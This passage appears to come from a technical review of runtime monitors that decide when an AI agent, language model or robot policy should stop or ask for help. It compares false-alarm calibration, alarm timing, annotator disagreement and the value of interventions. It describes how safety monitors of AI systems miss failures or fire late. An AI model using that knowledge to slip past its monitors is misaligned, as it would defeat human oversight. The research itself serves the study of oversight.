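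Such a high reference makes sense only because the monitor also fires during healthy work. For example, one of its seven rules holds until eight steps after the agent's third edit. With the chosen stake of 0.328, firing multiplies the capital by 1.066 and not firing multiplies it by 0.768. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100. A monitor that fires at every step reaches that level at step 73, and one that has missed a few steps can reach it at step 100 only if it has fired at least 95 times.

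On the other 120 runs, the method stopped 29 of 98 failures (29.6 per cent) and 3 of 22 successes (13.64 per cent). It saved 34.46 per cent of the tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes.

Setting the alarm at 100 limits false alarms to 1 per cent only for the part of the budget assigned to the bet. Chen and colleagues allowed another 10 per cent for successful runs in which the monitor's average chance of firing exceeds the reference. If the reference is right, the false-alarm rate should therefore be at most 11 per cent. The observed rate of 13.64 per cent, or three false alarms in 22 runs, is easily compatible with a true rate of 11 per cent, and also with any true rate from about 3 to 35 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, three or more false alarms would occur in about one in 750 such tests.

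The reference comes from a limited sample, and Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the rules and to calibrate them. Their full guarantee covers this if the runs within each class are exchangeable and swapping some training runs for others would barely change the monitor's behaviour. With 34 successes, the guarantee is loose. A simplified form of their bound is at least 36 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the learning is perfectly stable.

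The evidence for detection is also weaker than the token saving suggests. Of the 32 stopped runs, 91 per cent were failures, compared with 82 per cent of all 120 runs. If 32 runs were stopped at random, three or fewer would be successes about one time in ten.

The binary signal did not distinguish between two of the stopped runs. In one, the agent kept repeating an edit that could not succeed because the text it was trying to replace was not in the file. In the other, it had already changed the right setting and was checking the documentation. The monitor had fired at every step in both, so they had the same capital and both stopped at step 73.

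### Testing whether the average risk is too high

Both methods so far judge a single run. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether a system in service still keeps its average loss within a tolerated level $\varepsilon$. After every decision, the outcome becomes known and gives a loss $z_t$ between 0 and 1. For the lander's trigger, $z_t$ could be 1 for a nominal flight with a false alarm and 0 for one without, and $\varepsilon$ would be the false-alarm budget. The null hypothesis is

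$$E[z_t \mid \text{past}] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } t,$$

and the capital is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The gambler fixes each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing $z_i$. With a budget of 5 per cent and a stake of 2, a flight with a false alarm multiplies the capital by 2.9 and a flight without one multiplies it by 0.9. If 5 per cent of flights have false alarms, the average multiplier is 1. If the rate rises to 20 per cent, the capital typically reaches 100 after about 36 flights.

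The null hypothesis limits the false-alarm rate conditional on the past, which is stricter than limiting the average rate. Suppose half of all afternoons are windy, and 10 per cent of nominal flights have a false alarm on windy afternoons but none do on calm ones. The overall rate is 5 per cent. But once a false alarm has occurred, the afternoon must be windy, so the next nominal flight that afternoon has a 10 per cent chance of one. The null hypothesis is therefore false for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the bound doesn't cover an alarm the test raises as a result. An operator who cares only about the yearly average would call that alarm false. Covering it would require setting $\varepsilon$ at 10 per cent, which makes real deterioration slower to detect.

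Limiting the risk at every step also causes trouble within an episode, because ordinary scores often rise towards the end. Suppose a rule fires at 2 per cent of the first 400 steps of a healthy flight and at 30 per cent of the last 100. A test that limits the risk at every step needs a reference of 30 per cent. Learn then Bet limits only the running average of these conditional risks, which never exceeds 7.6 per cent here, so it can use a much lower reference.

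In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) propose a betting alarm of the stricter kind for agents that look up documents and call tools. They also calibrate an ordinary threshold on whole runs. The betting alarm's bound depends on the assumption that every factor averages at most 1 given the past, which is hard to check for a single run. A healthy agent may make several poor searches before finding the right document, and its expected risk may stay above the target during those searches. The method uses both a raw risk score, available at once, and an audited label that arrives later. An alarm during the run must use the raw score, so its bound applies to expected scores, not actual failures.

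The test by Timans and colleagues works better between episodes than within them, because between episodes the operator can find out whether the last call for help was needless. It assumes little about how conditions change, but it can take many episodes. In the AgentDojo test, Gao's activation monitor had false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases, against a budget of 10 per cent. If those cases had arrived one at a time, a gambler betting that the budget was broken would have ended with at most 13 times the starting money, whatever constant stake they chose. With a 5 per cent limit on wrongly declaring the budget broken, the test requires 20 times the starting money before it does so.

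An operator can also run the test on many candidate thresholds in parallel and discard any whose capital reaches the limit. The guarantee then holds for every threshold over the whole deployment, but it doesn't cover switching to whichever threshold looks best at the moment.

### How much a single calibrated threshold gives up

The simplest alternative is a constant threshold on the score itself. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets such a threshold on a verifier's score in two ways. One is equivalent to the plain rank rule, and the other gives a high-probability guarantee like that of a certified threshold.

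The methods need different data, and their error levels limit different things:

| Method | Data needed | What the error level limits |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | nominal runs | share of nominal runs with a false alarm |
| E-valuator | nominal and failed runs | share of nominal runs with a false alarm |
| Learn then Bet | nominal and failed runs | the same share, after adding the allowance for the reference |
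| Average-risk test | the outcome of each decision in service | chance of ever raising a false alarm in the whole deployment |

The average-risk test's false-alarm limit covers a whole deployment, while under the other methods false alarms add up from run to run. Its warning also means that the budget has been exceeded, not that the lander needs help now.

The lander's operator has thirty fault-free flights and no examples of faults, so only the single threshold is ready to use. E-valuator would need examples of faults and a separate classifier for each of 500 steps, the last of which would have to work from 500 earlier scores. The single threshold needs neither, though the verifier that produces its score may have needed labelled mistakes for training.

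Schirmer and colleagues compared the two directly for cases where failures are available. They gave each monitor the same verifier scores and calibration data, and tested E-valuator with both Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ and its certified threshold. In the first task, two language models solved mathematical problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90 per cent right and Mistral-7B got 26 per cent.

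All the methods stayed within their false-alarm budgets except E-valuator with Ville's threshold, which exceeded budgets of 5 and 10 per cent on Mistral's solutions. That version caught the most errors at small budgets, partly because it raised more false alarms than the budgets allowed. With certified thresholds, E-valuator and the single threshold caught about the same share of errors. On two collections of harmful material, E-valuator with its certified threshold caught the most in conversations where people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, while the single threshold caught the most in single exchanges.

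The single threshold gave earlier alarms in both kinds of test. On the mathematical problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while E-valuator flagged them much later. One explanation is that a ratio of whole score histories takes time to build up, while one very bad step is enough to cross a constant threshold. The measure may exaggerate the difference because it averages only over the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult failures near the end has a later average.

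Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite order on problems from the same collection. At a 30 per cent budget, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run, while the other methods, including a certified threshold on the verifier's score, took at least 6.8. The two papers used different agents and verifiers, so neither result shows which method is generally faster. Sadhuka and colleagues also monitored some agents that used tools, while Schirmer and colleagues monitored only solutions and conversations.

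A per-step model should help most when the meaning of a score changes during a run, for instance if a low score is common at the start but alarming near the end. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that a constant threshold can't use that difference. Rescaling the score by its normal level at each step, as FAIL-Detect's bands do for robots, accounts for some of the difference and requires only nominal episodes.

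The two papers also differ on whether a sequential test can limit missed failures instead of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues say E-valuator can't, and they limit missed failures with their own threshold by calibrating it on failed runs. Sadhuka and colleagues say it can, by swapping the two hypotheses. But that produces a different trigger, which treats every run as failing until the scores show otherwise and so would have to ask for help by default.

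On Mistral's solutions, the choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier, a model trained to judge mathematical steps, with the solver's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30 per cent, the monitor then caught about 50 per cent of wrong solutions, down from over 90 per cent, whether it used a density ratio or a single threshold.

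## Do alarms within the budget come in time and improve the outcome?

A trigger can stay within its false-alarm budget, catch nearly every failure and still be useless, because its alarms come too late to act on or the help doesn't work. The main objection to judging triggers by their TPR at a fixed budget is that TPR, like AUROC, doesn't measure when an alarm came or what happened after it.

### Equal AUROC, different warnings

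*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREWARN, a test that keeps the fixed budget and also checks when alarms come. It requires failures with a known onset. Using validation data, the tester fixes a threshold that keeps the share of healthy cases with an alarm within the budget. The tester then applies that threshold to the test data and compares the time of each first alarm with the onset of the failure.

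Their example is a language model that gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit of 4,096 tokens. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models. In the main test set, between 3 and 9 per cent of the responses ended in such a loop. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test set. These are some of the results for one model, Apertus, at a 5 per cent budget:

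| Monitor | AUROC | Loops caught | Caught before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after |
| Length only | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Repeated words in recent text | 0.998 | 100% | 27% | 230 tokens after |
| Activation probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Probe with adapters | 0.999 | 100% | 70% | 214 tokens before |

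The fourth column is a share of the loops caught. The adapters are small trainable additions to the layers below the probe.

The length rule gives the last token of a response a score of 1 if the response has reached the length limit, and every other token a score of 0. A response counts as a failure only if its loop continues to the limit, so every failure scores 1. About 0.2 per cent of healthy responses also score 1, and these ties count half, so the AUROC is $1 - 0.002/2 = 0.999$. But the alarm comes only at the last token, too late to change the outcome. Even random flags reach an AUROC of 0.89, because failing responses are longer and have more chances of a high score. Length could raise AUROC in the same way in any benchmark where agents fail mainly by running out of time.

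AUROC depends only on the highest score in each response, wherever it occurs. To demonstrate this, De Negri and colleagues rearranged the scores of three probes within each response and left the highest score unchanged, so neither the AUROC nor the threshold moved. When they kept only the highest score, 1 or 2 per cent of the first alarms came before the onset. When they shuffled the scores at random, about 95 per cent did. (Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, since it moves scores from inside the loop to the start of the response.)

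They also compared 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus to see which validation measure best predicts early warning. They measured early warning by coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flags. Rankings by validation AUROC and test coverage put about two in three pairs of training methods in the same order (Kendall's rank correlation 0.33). For validation coverage and test coverage, it was 97 pairs in 100 (0.94). AUROC's own ranking was fairly stable from validation to test, with about 90 pairs in 100 in the same order (0.79), so noise doesn't explain its weak agreement with coverage.

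Coverage is a less suitable measure for a trigger that hands over control at its first alarm. The adapters raised coverage from 19 to 52 per cent, but the share of loops caught before onset rose only from 66 to 70 per cent, because most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early flag. Many of the extra flags also came long before onset.

The share of alarms that come before the onset can also mislead, because it leaves out the loops a monitor missed. This share was similar for the repetition rule (27 per cent) and random flags (25 per cent). But random flags caught only 32 per cent of the loops, so they gave an early alarm on 8 per cent of all loops, compared with 27 per cent for the rule.

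A stricter budget makes alarms later. At a 5 per cent budget, the probe with adapters typically fired 214 tokens before the onset. At 1 per cent, it typically fired 41 tokens after the onset, and only 43 per cent of its first alarms came before it. As operators tighten the budget, they may therefore lose the time to act long before they lose detections.

Early alarms also became less common when the prompts changed. On Llama, another of the three models, the plain probe gave early alarms for 59 per cent of the loops it caught in the main test set, but only 20 per cent on prompts from two new sources. It still caught almost every loop on the new prompts, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 1 per cent. On the third model, Mistral, it caught 99 per cent of loops in the main test, but only 26 per cent of those before the onset. Checking only the false-alarm budget and the detection rate would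 not have revealed the late alarms on either model.

De Negri and colleagues studied single responses generated without tools, and they did not act on the warnings. On Apertus and Llama, loops also tend to start later than healthy responses end, so the probes may have partly learned to react to length.

### Why delay needs the other two rates beside it

The detection delay is $a - o$, where $o$ is the step at which the failure begins and $a$ is the step of the first alarm. An early warning has a negative delay. A missed failure has no delay, so an average usually covers only the failures caught. Suppose a trigger catches 90 failures in 100, 50 of them after 5 steps and 40 after 60 steps. Its average delay is about 29 steps. If the operator raises the threshold so that the trigger misses the 40 slow ones but still catches the other 50 after 5 steps, the average falls to 5 steps, even though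 the trigger catches no failure sooner.

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. A trigger that fires at the first step of every episode, for example, is never late. Delays can therefore be compared only at the same false-alarm rate and with missed failures counted. One way is to lock the threshold and report the share of all failures caught within 10, 50 or 100 steps of onset.

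Time-weighted accuracy, a measure used for robot policies, combines correctness and earliness by giving more credit to earlier alarms. In a simple version, a failed episode of $T$ steps with its first alarm at step $a$ earns $1 - a/T$, and nothing if no alarm comes. A nominal episode earns 1 if the trigger stays silent and 0 otherwise. The result is the average of the two groups' means. A trigger that catches 90 per cent of failures halfway through, with 5 per cent false alarms, gets

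$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.5 + 0.95) = 0.70 .$$

A trigger that catches every failure a tenth of the way through, with 35 per cent false alarms, scores 0.775, which is higher than the other trigger's score even though it raises seven times as many false alarms. FIPER's per-step thresholds came out best in much the same way, despite a 35 per cent false-alarm rate. This simple version of the score also counts time from the start of the episode, so an alarm exactly at the onset of the lander's fault earns 0.67 if the fault begins at step 166 of 500, but only 0.20 if it begins at step 400.

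The loss of information matters when comparing new detectors, such as the one Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. A flow-based policy starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards an action, following a learned velocity. The detector trains several copies of the policy and measures how much their velocities differ:

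$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl\|v_i - v_j\bigr\|^2 ,$$

taken over pairs of copies $i$ and $j$ and over the steps from noise ($s=0$) towards a finished action ($s=1$). If there are two good ways round an obstacle, each copy may scatter its actions over both, but the copies agree with one another and the score stays low. It rises when they have too little data to agree. Römer and colleagues report an overall accuracy in detecting failures 8 percentage points above that of earlier methods. A single figure of this kind can't show separately how many failures the detector missed, how many good runs it interrupted and how late it was.

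### People may not agree on when to step in

An alarm's delay is meaningful only if the onset it is measured from is well defined. A loop does have a first token, and the human reviewers kept the marked starting point in 74 to 92 per cent of the responses they confirmed as loops, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the reviewers could see the mark while they checked it.

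The right moment to interrupt an agent is harder to determine. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three people to review the same 56 actions of a coding agent that was fixing a bug. Each person worked alone, using the same written instructions, and marked where the agent should pause, reconsider or say what was unclear to it. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with no action common to all three. Their agreement on whether an action needed any intervention was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.047 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

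All three annotators never flagged the same action, but this means little by itself because random flagging at these rates would produce only about 0.25 such actions on average. Agreement between two annotators is more informative. It occurred on six actions, compared with the four to five expected from random flagging. This comparison is strict because it counts flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement, and it covers only one run, in which the agent eventually fixed the bug. One annotator also flagged 53 of the 56 actions at first and had to start again with clearer instructions.

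One run can't establish how much people disagree in general, but it is a good reason to distrust a delay measured from one person's labels. For a trigger that calls for help, the alternative is to let some runs continue with help and some without, and compare the results.

### What the help achieves

Vasudev and colleagues did so with their critic, the one with an AUROC of 0.94 that lowered MiniMax's success by about 25 percentage points. It intervened when it put the chance of failure above 0.6, so its threshold did not come from a false-alarm budget. Would a better threshold have rescued it? They tried six, from 0.4 to 0.9, with another agent, Qwen-3-8B, on 100 question-answering tasks. None reached the success rate of the agent left alone. They also tried rules that did not need the critic:

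| When the system undoes the agent's last action | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| Critic's estimate above 0.6 | 51% |
| Critic's estimate above 0.7, the best threshold | 54% |
| Random steps, as often as the critic | 49% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| Only in runs that would otherwise fail | 65% |

Differences of a few points are within the noise, since the critic at 0.6 averaged 54.7 per cent in the main experiment. But its accurate predictions had no clear benefit, because choosing steps at random did almost as well.

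The last row is an estimate for a perfect detector, one with no false alarms and no misses. Such a detector ruins no good runs, so the gain in success is $p\,r$, where $p$ is the share of runs that fail and $r$ is the share of those failures that the help rescues. The agent failed 43 per cent of the time and the gain was just under 8 points, so undoing an action rescued fewer than one failure in five. Better detection could not increase the gain beyond this. For comparison, running each task twice and always picking the better result would have reached 68 per cent success.

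Help can be worth more when it tells the agent something useful, as Dubey found in a repair experiment. Agents had to gather figures with tools and report a total. Fixed checks flagged the faulty runs, for instance by recomputing the total or confirming that the agent had made every required call. The behavioural monitor, whose detection rates at a 5 per cent budget varied so widely, played no part in the main result. The system took each of 55 wrong runs back to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there:

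| What the agent received | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another try | 16% |
| An instruction to check again | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The check's finding, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Another try sometimes succeeds by luck, so the repair should be compared with simple retries. The repair succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and simple retries 16 per cent. Only that difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the testing of several variants. Over all 120 runs, the repair raised success from 52 to 73 per cent, while simple retries, at their 16 per cent rate, would have raised it to about 60. The repair did not harm any correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any.

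These checks mostly work on the finished answer, so the alarms came about as late as possible. They were still in time because the system could return to an earlier step before delivering the answer. That isn't possible for the lander or for an agent that has already sent an email.

Dubey also tried repairs after alarms from the behavioural monitor, in 25 runs with five kinds of deliberately caused failure. All 21 alarms led to a repair attempt, but retrying fixed only one kind of failure, drift from the agent's goal, in four runs out of five. Retrying a broken tool, for example, gives the same broken result. Even when a retry doesn't fix the failure, the alarm can save time. Agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

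### Triggers judged by what they earn

Danesh and colleagues evaluated triggers only by the return earned, minus a penalty for expert control. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 simulated environments: grid mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. Their summary measure, which they call "AUC", is the area under the curve of average return against that penalty, not the area under an ROC curve.

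Most of the triggers measured how unsure the novice was of its next action, for example by the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely actions. Another used Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The simplest triggered help requests at random, with a fixed probability.

Since the novice can't practise with the real expert, Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds by training a weaker novice on only a few tasks and using the original novice as its expert. For each score, they tried thresholds at every tenth percentile and kept the one with the highest average return. Unlike a false-alarm budget, this method allows needless requests as long as the threshold gives the best average return.

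No method earned the highest return in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random requests beat more sophisticated triggers in several environments. Scores based on the novice's confidence did clearly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

Poorly chosen thresholds were not the main cause. When Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds using the real expert and test conditions, returns barely improved in most environments. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same access did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. It could learn patterns of asking for help that no threshold on a single score can produce. However, no operator could train this policy before deployment. The experts were also programs, so the results may not hold for human helpers.

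### What help does to later scores

Calibration usually happens with the trigger switched off. Once it is on, each call changes what the agent does next, and therefore its later scores. Vasudev and colleagues describe a pattern in which the system undoes a correct first action and the agent takes this as a sign that its answer was wrong. The agent drops the answer and begins an unnecessary search, which leads to further interventions until the allowance of three runs out. Nearly all the harm in the question-answering runs began in the first two steps.

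An expert's help can have the same effect. Danesh and colleagues point out that the novice has never worked with the expert, so the expert's presence is itself a change from the training conditions. An expert pilot might stabilize the lander in a position the agent would never have reached alone. When the agent takes over again, its novelty score may be high even though the craft is safe. A running total also stays above the threshold after a successful rescue unless someone resets it. After a reset, a threshold calibrated on whole episodes no longer fits the remaining part of the episode.

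A limit on the share of nominal episodes with any alarm still holds when help is available. Until the first alarm, the trigger has changed nothing, so the episode runs as it would without help. If at most 5 per cent of nominal episodes would raise any alarm with the trigger off, the same limit applies with it on, provided that "nominal" means that the agent would have managed alone. A limit on the average number of alarms per episode may not carry over, because that average includes alarms after the first. Rates measured over repeated attempts may not carry over either, as Gao points out about the AgentDojo results, which count alarms over ten completed attempts at each case. A system that stops at its first alarm would never make the later attempts, so it would need a new evaluation.

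The proviso matters because operators see only the final result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 episodes would fail without help. The trigger catches 60 of them and raises false alarms in 45 of the other 900, or 5 per cent. Help rescues 50 of the 60 and causes no new failures.

| | Trigger off | Help given |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 900 | 950 |
| of which with an alarm | 45 (5%) | 95 (10%) |
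| Failed episodes | 100 | 50 |
| of which with an alarm | 60 (60%) | 10 (20%) |

The trigger is working as intended, but if the operator counts every alarm in a successful episode as false, the false-alarm rate appears to have doubled and the detection rate to have fallen by two-thirds. Both figures look worse as the help improves.

Recalibrating on such records would make the problem worse. If the operator uses all successful episodes, the high scores of the rescued ones raise the threshold, so the trigger catches fewer failures. Leaving out every episode with an alarm also removes the highest nominal scores, so the threshold falls with each recalibration and false alarms increase.

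Where a failure is tolerable, the operator can avoid both errors by suppressing the trigger in a random tenth of episodes while still recording the scores. In this example, that would give about 90 nominal episodes, more than the 59 needed to certify a 5 per cent budget, but it would also allow about five failures that help would have prevented.
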